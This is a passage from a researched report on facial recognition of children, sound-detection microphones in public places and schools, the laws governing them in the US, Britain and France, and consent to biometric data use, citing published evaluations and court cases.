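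The reported figures are equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects the right child as often as it accepts the wrong one. For photographs taken three years apart, the rate was 2.49% with the original MagFace, 1.83% after training on real photographs alone, and 0.98% after adding synthetic ones. For photographs six months apart, it fell from 1.18% to 0.07%.

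If the method also works elsewhere, software makers could reduce errors without collecting millions of real children's photographs, which would be a serious intrusion. But Hossain and Schuckers have not yet tried it on other recognition programs or collections of photographs, or checked whether it helps some ethnic groups more than others. They tested gaps of no more than three years, and the steepest losses in the Clarkson data come later.

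### Walking past a live camera

All these children were posing for a photographer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is closer to street conditions. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reused video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. During these deployments, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some teenage police cadets, walked repeatedly through crowds of 7,000 to 38,000 people.

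At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, which differs from the scale used in London, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. The laboratory expects a false alert for one passer-by in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the watchlist, and for one in 57,000 with 1,800 images. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven false alerts, triggered by three people.

| Group | True positive identification rate at threshold 55 |
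|---|---|
| Aged 12–20 | 86.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 87.6% |
| Aged 30–41 | 92.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 90.4% |
| Black men | 94.3% |
| Black women | 87.8% |
| Asian men | 92.4% |
| Asian women | 89.2% |
| White men | 86.5% |
| White women | 88.8% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Rates varied slightly more with the place and day than with the person, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Nobody aged 12 to 20 triggered a false alert at this threshold.

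These results are fairly good news for teenagers, but they provide little evidence about children of 6 or 9. The youngest volunteers were 12, and the laboratory put them in the same group as 20-year-olds. The test watchlist also included almost no younger children, so the test could barely measure how often the software mistakes one small child for another. The reference photographs were taken under ideal conditions, indoors and face on, on the same day as the video.

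The software became unfair at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the laboratory expects about one Black woman in 375 to trigger a false alert, well above the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000 for most deployments. No white volunteer triggered a false alert at that setting. The laboratory considers the software equitable at 55, but so few false alerts occurred there that the test could have missed a real difference between groups.

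### Ethnicity and sex in searches of stored photographs

The most unequal results come from retrospective facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec software that British forces used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody images for people who were not among them, so every match was false. At a low threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, a figure Liberty criticised, and 0.4% for Black men, so the average for all Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women.

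The rate also varied with age. It was 3.3% for people aged 12 to 20 and 5.2% for those in their twenties, but only 0.1% for those over 41. Someone searching for an unknown teenager is therefore far more likely to get a wrong name than someone searching for a pensioner.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people in the database, down from 99.0%. The rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* states that the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which fits a low threshold but not 0.9. It describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances", which understates an error rate of almost one in ten.

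A false match in these searches can lead detectives to treat someone in the database as a suspect, so that person is usually the one at risk, rather than the person in the new image. Officers check the results first, but the laboratory did not measure how many errors they catch.

Software can avoid such bias. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the results of the same test on the software chosen for a new Home Office service. Over a middle range of thresholds, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no false matches, so every group got the same result. Differences by age, ethnicity and sex appeared only outside that range. The photographs were clear and the youngest person was again 12, so results could be very different for a blurred still of a seven-year-old.

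### Why Essex Police paused

Essex Police use Corsight's software at a threshold of 55. Their *Equality impact assessment* (2026) records four false alerts among almost 2.6 million faces, three of them within nine days in August 2025. In the last of these, officers stopped someone who looked very similar to a missing child at high risk, whose side-on photograph was on the watchlist. The match scored 75.46, so raising the threshold to 63, at which the laboratory found no false alerts, would not have prevented it.

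The force suspended its cameras that day, 26 August. It has since set a minimum size for faces on the watchlist and raised the minimum for faces on camera. These changes address small, blurred pictures, which caused some of the earlier errors, but they may not exclude a large photograph taken from the side. Families of missing children may have few pictures to choose from, so this problem could easily recur.

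In a later public explanation, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police gave a different reason for the pause: a University of Cambridge study had found bias. The equality assessment mentions both reasons. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an ICO audit reported in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

The Cambridge researchers tested the system with 188 actors in February 2025. At a threshold of 55, it recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory measured 89% at the same threshold. Both studies found that conditions such as location affect the result, and the laboratory ran the software on video from other forces' deployments. The Cambridge figure is probably the better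 guide for a parent in Essex, because the researchers set out to reproduce a deployment there, although the supplier says it has since improved the software.

The system recognised Black actors more often than white ones, by about ten in every 100, and men more often than women. It showed no such difference in false alerts. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth reported that the cameras were more likely to target Black people. That is a fair description for people the police want to arrest, since a wanted white man is more likely to go unrecognised. For missing people, the disadvantage is reversed. If the results for adults apply to children, the cameras would be more likely to miss a white girl than a Black boy.

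Essex Police say their records of alerts and arrests show no disparity between groups. But they do not routinely record the ethnicity, age or sex of people on their watchlists, so they cannot tell from these records whom the cameras missed.

The force resumed in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, had advised that lowering it to 51 would find only 1.7% more people and might not be worth the extra false alarms. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert.

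### The warning about under-13s

The College of Policing warns forces that children up to the age of 13 are harder to recognise and harder to tell apart. Facial recognition systems miss more true matches and make more false ones with these children, so no match threshold gives results as good as those for adults.

When officers add a child to a watchlist, the risk of a false alert falls mainly on other children. A nine-year-old is unlikely to resemble anyone on a watchlist of adults, but if the list includes another nine-year-old, every child of about that age who passes has a higher chance of being stopped. The College tells officers that, before asking for permission to add a child under 13, they should get legal advice, as well as technical advice on whether the software can produce an accurate alert from the photograph they have.

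Essex Police generally leave under-13s off their watchlists unless there is a significant risk of harm, such as when a missing child is in danger. The rule is sensible, but it means the force uses the software on young children only in the most urgent cases, when failing to recognise a child would do the most harm.

The College also worries that if criminals learn that cameras often fail to recognise a certain group, they may recruit people from that group to avoid detection. Gangs that already use children as couriers would have another reason to do so.

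### How many alerts would be right?

Suppose *N* people who are not on the watchlist pass a camera, and the false positive identification rate is *f*. The system will produce about *Nf* false alerts. If *m* sought children also pass, and the true positive identification rate is *t*, it will produce about *mt* correct ones. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

*mt* / (*mt* + *Nf*).

If one missing 14-year-old girl passes through a busy station and nobody else on the watchlist does, *m* = 1. In this example, *N* is 38,000, the largest crowd in the National Physical Laboratory's test, which passed in eight hours on Oxford Street, and *t* is 87%, the laboratory's figure for people aged 12 to 20. With 1,800 images on the watchlist, *f* is 1 in 57,000, so there would be about 0.67 false alerts in the day. The share of alerts that are right would be 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.67), or about 57%.

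No published test gives *t* when the only photograph is several years old. With an illustrative value of 50%, the share falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.67), or about 43%.

| False positive identification rate | False alerts among 38,000 people | Share right, recent photograph (*t* = 87%) | Share right, old photograph (*t* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 57,000 (watchlist of 1,800) | 0.67 | 57% | 43% |
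| 1 in 5,700 (watchlist of 18,000) | 6.7 | 12% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the College's suggested limit) | 38 | 2% | 1% |

The old photograph does more harm than the last column shows. Officers can check a false alert in a few minutes, but half the time the girl would now walk through the station without triggering an alert, and nobody would know the system had missed her.

The size of the watchlist affects the share of correct alerts even more. If officers loaded only the girl's photograph, the laboratory's results imply about one false alert in 100 million passers-by, and almost every alert would be correct. That rate comes from comparing adults and teenagers with a mixed watchlist, so it would be higher for a six-year-old in a crowd of schoolchildren. Still, the effect of watchlist size is a strong practical reason not to add a missing child to a list of 16,000 other people.

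The true value of *f* may be lower than the laboratory's estimate. Essex Police compared 2.6 million faces with watchlists of about 2,000 people on average. The laboratory's estimate implies about 50 false alerts, but the force recorded four. At the rate Essex recorded, 94% of alerts in the first example would be right. The force may have been lucky, or its watchlists may have contained fewer people from the groups that the software confuses most.

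The Clarkson figures, such as 87.24% for a photograph taken six years earlier, are too high to use for *t*, because the software in that study wrongly accepted one pair of strangers in 1,000. At that setting, a passer-by compared with 1,800 watchlist images would have a more than 80% chance of falsely matching at least one of them. A live system needs a far stricter threshold, which would miss more children. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one false acceptance in 10,000, their overall verification rate fell from 95.48% to 82.25%. The software in the laboratory's live test made about one false match in 100 million comparisons, a rate 10,000 times lower still.

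Deb and colleagues came closer to measuring *t*, because they also searched for each child among all 919. Their combined system ranked the right child first in 77.86% of searches after one year and 75.39% after seven, and they concluded that identifying missing children after seven years was feasible. But they allowed a false match in 1% of searches for children who were not in the collection. A detective could handle that rate by checking each candidate before contacting a family, whereas at the station it would mean 380 false alerts in a day for one missing girl.

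## Microphones in public places: what they detect and what the law allows

A microphone may pick up a girl's scream where a camera cannot recognise her, such as behind a wall, in an unlit underpass or in a toilet cubicle. It needs no photograph of her, so it avoids the problem of matching a growing child's face to an old picture. But it also picks up nearby conversations, which the law in several countries protects more strictly than faces.

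### When nobody calls for help

Emergency help usually begins with a phone call. A child who has been shot may be unable to make one, and people who hear the shots may mistake them for fireworks or assume that somebody else has called. Sound detectors can send an alert without a caller. Esparza says in *Smart sound detection solutions expanding in the UK* that instant alerts to gunshots or cries for help let the emergency services respond faster.

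Sound can also show operators where to look, since they cannot watch a hundred screens at once. In the French city of Orléans, microphones picked up suspicious noises and turned the nearest camera towards them.

In a 2020 written question to the French government, *Expérimentation de la signature du son*, Fugit called sound detection less intrusive than facial recognition and wanted a law that would let cities test it before the 2024 Olympics. He has a point about devices that report only a type of sound, a time and a place. The case for sound detection is strongest for gunshots, which are rare, contain no words and nearly always mean danger. It is weaker for screams, angry voices and keywords, which often have innocent causes.

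### Gunshots, and the words around them

The American company ShotSpotter mounts microphones on telephone poles and tall buildings, about 20 per square mile. When its software detects a likely gunshot, company reviewers listen to the clip and decide whether it is gunfire. The police usually get an alert in under 45 seconds, according to WHYY's *Is this crime-fighting technique invading your privacy?* A police captain in Oakland, California, played the reporter a clip of 20 rounds and judged that there might be several shooters. Such clips help him decide how many cars to send.

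It is less clear whether the system reduces crime. Charlotte, North Carolina, dropped its contract because the alerts had led to few arrests or convictions. But an alert may still save a wounded teenager's life by bringing an ambulance two minutes sooner, even if the gunman escapes.

ShotSpotter's chief executive, Ralph Clark, said the microphones listen only for gunshots, and that the police receive only the shots and a few seconds of audio before and after them. But the system kept the full recordings for about 72 hours before recording over them, and courts have heard speech recorded by the sensors at least twice. In one case, a man who shot a police officer during an arrest in Oakland claimed he had not known it was the police. The recording contained the words "freeze, police", followed by the shot. In the other, in 2007, a dying man shouted the nickname of the person who had shot him,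 and the recording helped convict the killer of murder.

Both recordings helped a court establish the truth. But the speakers in both cases apparently spoke within moments of the gunfire, so a sensor that kept only a few seconds of audio around each shot might have caught the same words. The two cases therefore do little to justify keeping three days of other audio.

Oakland resident Brian Hofer, who petitioned the city to end the contract and later chaired its privacy commission, feared that a small code change could make the microphones detect much more. WHYY reported that the company's new market was high school and college campuses.

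### Listening for anger in schools

By 2019, more than 100 sites in the United States had installed "aggression detectors", according to a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Jay Stanley of the ACLU wanted to ban them from schools. The software, from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence, scores sound for qualities such as pitch and roughness, and raises an alarm if the score stays high for long enough. It ignores volume because that depends on how far away the speaker is.

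Kao and Gillum, reporters at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, bought one of these detectors and tested it. *Methodology* describes how they recorded 40 pupils aged 15 to 18 at two schools, in New York and Connecticut. Groups of pupils played games such as Pictionary for about two hours with the device in the ceiling. Nobody behaved aggressively, but the software raised 565 false alarms, about one every 13 seconds. Screams and shouts caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, and laughter and cheering nearly all the rest.

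Staff would have received fewer notifications than that, because the device combines alarms that come close together. Kao and Gillum also warn that this rate does not represent a normal school day.

Pairs of pupils then acted out scenes of fear, frustration and anger, sang, and tried to scream aggressively. Human listeners counted a scream as aggressive if a reasonable school administrator would have gone to investigate it.

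| Sound | Times pupils made it | Times it set off the detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Cough | 11 | 4 | 36% |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams, and its alarms did little to distinguish aggressive screams from harmless ones. If one in 20 screams at a school were aggressive (a hypothetical figure), about 7% of the alarms set off by screams would be correct. Teachers would be called to 14 harmless screams for every aggressive one and would soon stop responding.

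The overall figure for misses understates the problem for children, because the software tended to ignore high-pitched shrieks, which a frightened six-year-old is likely to make. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, or that shrieks might resemble the baby cries the company had labelled as harmless in the training data. In the paired tests, the only speaking voices that caused false alarms were girls', and two girls regularly set off the detector just by talking, laughing or singing.

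The test covered one product, a few dozen teenagers and mostly acted screams, and newer software may do better. A school that wants to buy such software should ask for a similar test with children of the age it teaches. The detectors may also suit some places better than others. *Hearing Problems*, a summary of the investigation, reports that a hospital in Florida found them useful for sending guards to unruly visitors early, while one in New Jersey cancelled a $22,000 pilot. Children in a school corridor shriek for fun much more often than hospital visitors do.

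Even a perfect detector of angry voices would miss people who become violent without raising their voices. *Hearing Problems* cites an audiologist who pointed out that only silence preceded the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

### Chosen words in a school toilet

Pupils vape and bully one another in school toilets because teachers rarely go in and cameras would be indecent. Some American schools have therefore installed sensors such as the Halo, a Motorola Solutions device that looks like a smoke detector. It detects vapour and can also detect the sounds of gunshots, aggression and spoken calls for help. A pupil who is being bullied could summon a teacher by saying a set phrase, but only if he knew the phrase and was willing to say it in front of the bullies.

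In August 2025, at the DEF CON hacking conference, Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia and a researcher known as Nyx showed that an attacker who could reach a Halo 3C over its network could take it over and eavesdrop through it. Motorola responded with a software update. Even if a school never intends to record anyone, whoever controls a microphone that can transmit speech can use it to listen. A device whose hardware could send only an alert would have been far less useful to an intruder.

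Keyword detection makes two kinds of mistake. The software can misrecognise speech, reporting a word that nobody said or missing one that somebody did. It can also recognise a word correctly but produce a misleading alert, because the word may appear in a joke, a song or a quotation. A girl who says "my dad is going to kill me" is probably exaggerating. Better speech recognition reduces only the first kind of mistake. To reduce the second, the software would have to analyse the rest of the conversation, and so process more of what children say. It may also miss a bully's threats if they are in slang or in a language it does not cover.

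In 2020 Daniel Dubois and colleagues played television programmes near several popular home voice assistants and counted how often the devices activated when nobody had said the wake-word. This happened 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. If 1,000 pupils each said 500 words a day near a school's microphones, that rate would produce about 70 false alerts a day. A school system might make fewer errors with newer software, or more if it listened for a long list of ordinary words, since companies choose wake-words partly for being distinctive.

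Accents also affect accuracy. Also in 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five leading American transcription systems, which made errors on 35% of words from Black speakers and 19% from white speakers. Transcription has improved greatly since, but a similar gap would make some children's calls for help more likely to be missed. Young children's speech is hard to transcribe for much the same reason that their faces are hard to recognise. Their voices change as they grow, and developers train most systems mainly on adults. Neither study tested children in a school, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a sensor in a school toilet would work.

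### Screams in the street

In July 2024 Westminster City Council (2024) announced 100 portable cameras for lampposts in central London, with software that responds to unusually loud noise and to sounds such as screams, explosions and gunshots. An alert gives operators at a control centre in another borough, Hammersmith & Fulham, immediate access to the footage. The contract was worth £1.2 million, according to Foot (2024), in *CCTV system to pick up ‘screams and gunshots’ too!*

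The council justified the network mainly by antisocial behaviour and fly-tipping (the illegal dumping of rubbish), neither of which often involves gunshots. In its announcement, the council gave no error rates and did not say whether the cameras keep any sound, the detail that matters most to people talking beneath them. Esparza reports tests of sound detectors in Birmingham as well as London.

In the United States, Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read number plates, but it also sells microphones that detect gunshots. In October 2025, Guariglia (2025) reported for the EFF, in *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices*, that the company was starting to offer police the detection of "human distress" through its existing network. He warned that the product could cause trouble for cities that adopted it.

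Nine months later, on 17 July 2026, Guariglia (2026) reported in *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio “Distress Detection” of Human Voices* that Flock would abandon its pilot. Nield (2026), in *'I don't believe that for a second'*, described the pilot as small and said critics doubted the company's assurance.

Flock's retreat suggests that public criticism can restrain a supplier even without a new law. But Hofer's worry about Oakland nearly came true, since a city that had agreed to microphones for detecting gunshots could have found them being used to detect voices. Residents cannot easily check that the feature is off, so the critics' doubts are reasonable even if Flock is telling the truth. An independent inspection of the software would settle the matter more reliably than either side's assurances.

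### When anyone can search what people said

The time it takes to listen used to protect people from most recordings. If each of ShotSpotter's 20 sensors in a square mile held 72 hours of sound, together they held 1,440 hours. Somebody listening eight hours a day would have needed 180 days to hear it all, by which time the system would have recorded over it sixty times. Transcription software removes that obstacle. Microphones in a corridor ceiling can catch a great many intelligible conversations, though those on tall buildings may catch few.

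A school could publish the list of words that a keyword detector detects, but staff can search an archive of recordings for any word. A head teacher investigating one fight could search the whole term's recordings for a pupil's name, for "pregnant", or for complaints about the head teacher. The results would include what pupils said about a girl who was never near a microphone. Cameras have no real equivalent, since film of two people talking does not show the person they are talking about.

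The search could sometimes help a child, for example by confirming a boy's account of a threat that no adult believed, weeks after he reported it. But a transcript leaves out the laughter that showed a threat was a joke, and a wrongly transcribed word looks no different from a correct one. Anyone who relies on a transcript to punish a pupil should therefore have to listen to the original sound. This would be fairer to the accused but more intrusive, because the recordings would have to be kept for longer.

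### The American test

U.S. federal law makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to deliberately intercept speech with a device. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* limits this protection to speakers who show that they expect not to be intercepted, in circumstances that justify the expectation. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1044 Definitions Oral Communication* explains that people would normally have a justified expectation at home or in an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. Streets, stations and school corridors fall between these extremes, where a whisper on an empty platform is more likely to be protected than a shout on a crowded one.

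The legal definition of interception covers the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents, which include any information about its substance or meaning. An automated detector that reports only gunshots does not acquire such information, but one that reports a chosen word arguably does, even if no person listens. The case is clearer for a system that produces a full transcript.

When Congress passed the statute in 1968, it found that people were using devices to eavesdrop on private conversations without any participant's consent. It concluded that only a court should authorise such interception, and only for major types of crime. If the speech it captures counts as protected, a microphone that runs all day to detect shouting is very different from the limited interception Congress had in mind.

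Under the test, an operator can weaken people's protection by warning them. If a sign says that microphones record sound in the corridor, a court may decide that nobody there could reasonably expect privacy. The statute might therefore cover less speech as governments put up microphones and signs in more places.

Stanley (2023), in *Firestorm Over Green Bay City Hall Surveillance Microphones*, explains that every state forbids recording a conversation in which the recorder takes no part, and that some states require permission from everyone in the conversation. These all-party consent laws make a large difference when, for example, a teacher secretly records her own meeting with a pupil, but less when the recorder is a ceiling microphone. Usually nobody talking beneath the microphone has agreed to be recorded, so it can break the law even in states that don't require everyone's permission.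 However, most state laws apply only where the speaker has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and courts have rarely decided what that means in public places.

### Green Bay City Hall

A dispute in Green Bay, Wisconsin, could have clarified the law. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), the city installed microphones in two city hall hallways between winter 2021 and summer 2022, after three reports of verbal assaults. Courthouse News reported that the mayor's lawyers identified the victims as city staff, a journalist and a voter. When council members asked about the microphones in February 2023, the mayor's office defended them, noted that the city's bus service and police offices had similar ones, and promised to post signs.

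The state Senate, one of its members and a former city councillor sued the city under Wisconsin's electronic surveillance law and the state and federal constitutions, according to WPR's *Green Bay Common Council votes to remove audio devices*. In March 2023 Judge Marc Hammer ordered the city to switch off the microphones while the case continued. He said people should have a right to a private conversation inside the building, according to NBC 26's *Judge orders Green Bay City Hall audio recording devices be temporarily turned off*. The council then voted to remove the devices, and to destroy the recordings once the lawsuit ended, according to WPR's *Green Bay settles audio device lawsuit ending a year long legal battle*.

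The city settled for $100,000 with the former councillor and $200,000 with the state, WTAQ reported, so no court gave a final ruling on whether the microphones were legal. In April 2026 a prosecutor announced that he would not charge the mayor. He said the city attorney's advice on the installation "complicates any prosecution", according to NBC 26.

The recordings are the best argument against the city. Stanley reports that a local television station obtained some of them and could clearly hear people in a hallway discussing medical problems. He also doubts that the microphones added much security, since anybody present can film an abusive visitor on a phone. His reasoning is persuasive for a dispute at a public counter, where there are witnesses, but not for an attack on someone who is alone. Even then, a panic button would help the victim more than a recording that nobody plays until the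 next day.

Stanley says these laws are the reason so few American surveillance cameras have microphones. An industry expert told him that installers rarely fit working microphones outside settings such as police interview rooms, and that operators seldom switch on the ones they have. Legal uncertainty has therefore protected conversations more than the few court decisions would suggest.

### Britain: off unless there is a reason

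British data protection law has no test like the American one, so it still protects people who talk in the street. The ICO's *How can we comply with the data protection principles* says organisations should not normally use surveillance systems to record conversations between members of the public, because this is highly intrusive and rarely justifiable. Organisations should keep sound recording off by default and use it only in exceptional circumstances, for instance when a member of staff presses a trigger switch.

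Before recording sound, an organisation needs evidence of a particular problem that recording must address, and it must have considered less intrusive methods and found that none would work. It must also warn people clearly about the sound recording, separately from any sign about cameras. The ICO is even stricter about toilets and changing rooms, where it would accept visual or audio recording only to deal with very serious concerns. A British school that wanted to record speech in its toilets to stop vaping would almost certainly not meet that standard.

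This guidance mainly covers recording conversations, with little on software that classifies a noise and immediately discards it. Westminster's cameras could comply if they keep no speech, or if they keep it only after a genuine alert and the council can show why it needs to. The public seems to share the regulator's concern about recording conversations. In an older poll for the ICO, seven in ten people opposed cameras that do this, according to ITPro's *ICO slams CCTV sound recording*.

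### France: microphones that turn cameras

France has gone further than Britain and stopped systems that made no recordings. The first was in Saint-Étienne, which planned to install street microphones to improve public order. In October 2019 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, warned the city that the project could break data protection law and could not go ahead without a proper legal basis. The government agreed in its reply to Fugit. It added that capturing sound indiscriminately could reveal people's politics, religion, health or sexual orientation, and that the penal code already punishes anyone who deliberately captures private speech without consent.

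Orléans tried again in 2021 with another supplier, Sensivic, and a more careful design. The microphones cut the sound into samples of about ten milliseconds, too short to contain a word, and compared them with stored patterns of breaking glass, bangs and cries. When a sample matched, the system turned the nearest camera towards the source and alerted an operator. The CNIL (2023) confirmed that the system neither recorded nor transmitted any sound and kept no data for longer than 64 milliseconds. The city argued that the devices only sensed vibrations and so handled no personal data.

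The Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024) found that the system handled personal data, because the camera could show the operator who had made the noise or was standing near it. Handling personal data requires a lawful basis, and the city claimed that the system served the mayor's policing powers. The court held that the system was not necessary for those powers, even if it was useful, and annulled the contract in July 2024. The distinction between useful and necessary matters throughout the surveillance debate, since almost any camera or microphone is useful to somebody.

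The CNIL had reached the same conclusion about the linked system, but it found that the microphones on their own, as Sensivic had set them up, handled no personal data. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group that brought the case, disagrees. It argues in *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* that someone must always respond to an alert, by camera or on foot, so the aim is always to identify people. This argument seems too broad, because a neighbour who hears a scream and rings the police also sends officers to find out who is involved, and nobody thinks her call is surveillance. The group has a better argument, because the CNIL itself wrote in its letter that only a specific law could adequately regulate such devices.

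No such law exists, and the rules have become clearer but not looser. Kurrant's *France Draws a Hard Line on Audio Capture in Video-Monitored Public Spaces* reports that in March 2026 the CNIL published guidance that rules out capturing sound on public streets. Indoors, for example at a reception desk, a threatened employee may switch on a recorder, which must have no link to the cameras and cover only the area around her. Her employer must delete the recording at once unless there was an incident.

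Judging by its announcement, Westminster's system detects screams and bangs and directs an operator to the camera images, much like the system the French court stopped. The British guidance contains no rule against linking sound detection to cameras.

### Why the law is stricter about sound

People on a street know that strangers can see them, and they dress and behave accordingly. They protect their conversations by lowering their voices and checking who is near. A hidden microphone defeats both precautions, whereas a camera mostly records what any passer-by could see. Speech also tends to reveal more than pictures do, as in Stanley's example of the hospital lobby.

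The difference is partly historical. Congress wrote its statute against wiretaps and bugs, decades before software could recognize a face in a crowd, and a silent film contains no "oral communication" for it to protect. The difference can also produce odd results. French law stopped a device that deleted every sound within 64 milliseconds, but the cameras linked to it could keep filming everyone in the street. Fugit is right that some listening is less intrusive than facial recognition. A rule based on whether a device captures words or identifies people would be less strict on a simple gunshot detector than on a camera that computes a template of every passing face.

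For conversations, though, the stricter treatment makes sense, especially for children. A template of a nine-year-old's face becomes less useful as she grows, but a recording of her telling a friend that she is afraid to go home will be just as revealing when she is 30.

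## Consent in public places, schools and shops

A school does a pupil little wrong by scanning her face to take payment for lunch if she has agreed to it and could easily use a card instead. She has a fair complaint if the school didn't ask her, even if the software works perfectly. Operators therefore tend to say that people have consented, sometimes on weak evidence, such as a sign on a wall or a form that a parent never returned.

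### What consent requires

European data protection law, which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. People must give consent by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

When a school uses facial recognition for lunch payments, informed consent means that the pupil knows the software will compute a template of her face, who will hold it and for how long. Consent is specific, so agreeing to pay for lunch this way does not allow the school to use the same template to take the register. If she withdraws consent, the school deletes the template and she goes back to paying by card.

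Consent is freely given only if a person can refuse without losing anything important. According to the ICO's *Case study*, on school canteens in North Ayrshire, Scotland, a school must offer a genuine alternative to facial recognition, such as a swipe card, a PIN or cash, and pupils who choose it must not wait longer or pay more.

### A warning sign in the street

A sign beside a police van informs only the people who read and understand it before the camera scans them. Walking past is hardly an affirmative act of consent, because most people were going that way anyway. People also cannot withdraw from a scan that has already finished.

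How freely a passer-by can refuse facial recognition depends mainly on how easy it is to avoid the cameras. British Transport Police marked alternative routes at stations, which gave a real choice to an adult with a few minutes to spare, but less of one to a child whose parents tell her to take the same way home every day. Refusing can also attract attention. In Romford in 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras. They photographed him anyway, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he swore at them.

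Better signs and easier detours would make the scan fairer, but the police would still not have people's consent, because they would be assuming that anyone who did not object had agreed.

### Why the police rely on legal powers

British police rely on their common law powers to prevent and detect crime, not on the consent of passers-by. They also rely on a part of data protection law written for law enforcement, which generally requires their use of biometric data to be strictly necessary. Not relying on consent is sensible, since a wanted person would refuse and few people feel free to say no to a police officer. The sign is there so that people know what is happening and can avoid it or complain about it.

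Critics such as Liberty conclude that the law must take the place of individual consent. If no individual can refuse, the public can agree only collectively, through a legislature that decides whom the police may look for and where. Supporters of police facial recognition can reply that nobody consents to speed cameras either. But that comparison supports the case for a statute, because Parliament passed specific legislation on speed cameras, under which the government must approve each type of device before its readings can serve as evidence.

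Opinion polls are a weaker substitute. The 80% support in London that Rowley cites shows that people like the general idea, but respondents were not choosing between particular watchlists or deletion periods. Even a vote in Parliament cannot fully replace individual consent, because a majority can approve scanning that mostly affects other people, and children cannot vote.

### Does going out mean accepting the cameras?

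Some people think that anyone who walks down a street full of cameras has accepted them. John Locke made a similar argument in 1689, when he held that merely travelling on the highway gives tacit consent to a government's laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard instead of jumping into the sea.

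The philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence can count as agreement. People must know that someone is asking for their consent, they must have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, these conditions are usually met. A camera in a high street does not meet these conditions, because nobody asks passers-by for their consent, and a girl who avoided every street with cameras might be unable to get to school.

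A better argument for recording in public, which doesn't depend on consent, is that people who go out know others can see them, so they can't reasonably expect privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum answers that people's expectations depend on where the information goes. A woman entering a clinic accepts that a neighbour may see her, but not that her employer will receive a list of her visits.

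The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in Geoffrey Peck's case in 2003. A council camera in Brentwood, Essex, had filmed him in the street with a knife just after he tried to kill himself, and the operator called the police, who got him help. The council later gave the footage to the media. The court found that this disclosure violated his right to privacy, even though he had been in a public street, because it exposed him far more than he could have foreseen. The camera may have saved Peck's life, which is a good argument for having it. People who go out plausibly accept being seen, and perhaps being filmed, but not necessarily every later use of the footage.

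### Who decides for a child?

A parent usually wants what is best for the child, but may sign a form without reading it. A school knows more about the system but wants families to say yes, so it is a poor judge of whether they should. The child has to live with the result, and she becomes better able to judge it as she grows up. English medical law allows for this, since the House of Lords held in *Gillick*, a 1985 case about contraception, that a child under 16 can consent to treatment once she understands it well enough. Other rules, such as China's requirement of parental consent for children under 14, use a fixed age.

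In England and Wales, a pupil or any parent can veto a school's use of the pupil's biometric data. The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026), the guidance for England, explains that a school must notify each parent of a pupil under 18 and get written consent from at least one. The school cannot go ahead if another parent objects in writing. A pupil of any age can also refuse, without having to do so in writing, and the refusal overrides the parents' consent. For a child in care, the local authority can consent without the school notifying the birth parents.

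A six-year-old's refusal therefore overrides the consent of both parents, while a 15-year-old's consent is not enough without a parent's. The risks justify this difference, because a child who refuses by mistake has to carry a swipe card, whereas one who agrees by mistake has given away a template of her face. Few six-year-olds know they can refuse, so the rule works only if schools explain it in words they understand, as the guidance recommends.

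Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* goes further, arguing that children generally cannot legally consent and that a school's power over its pupils also undermines their parents' ability to choose freely. The first claim is too broad for Britain, where the ICO thinks most secondary school pupils can decide for themselves. The second deserves more attention, because it could make consent invalid even if a school did everything else right.

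### Taking the register in Skellefteå

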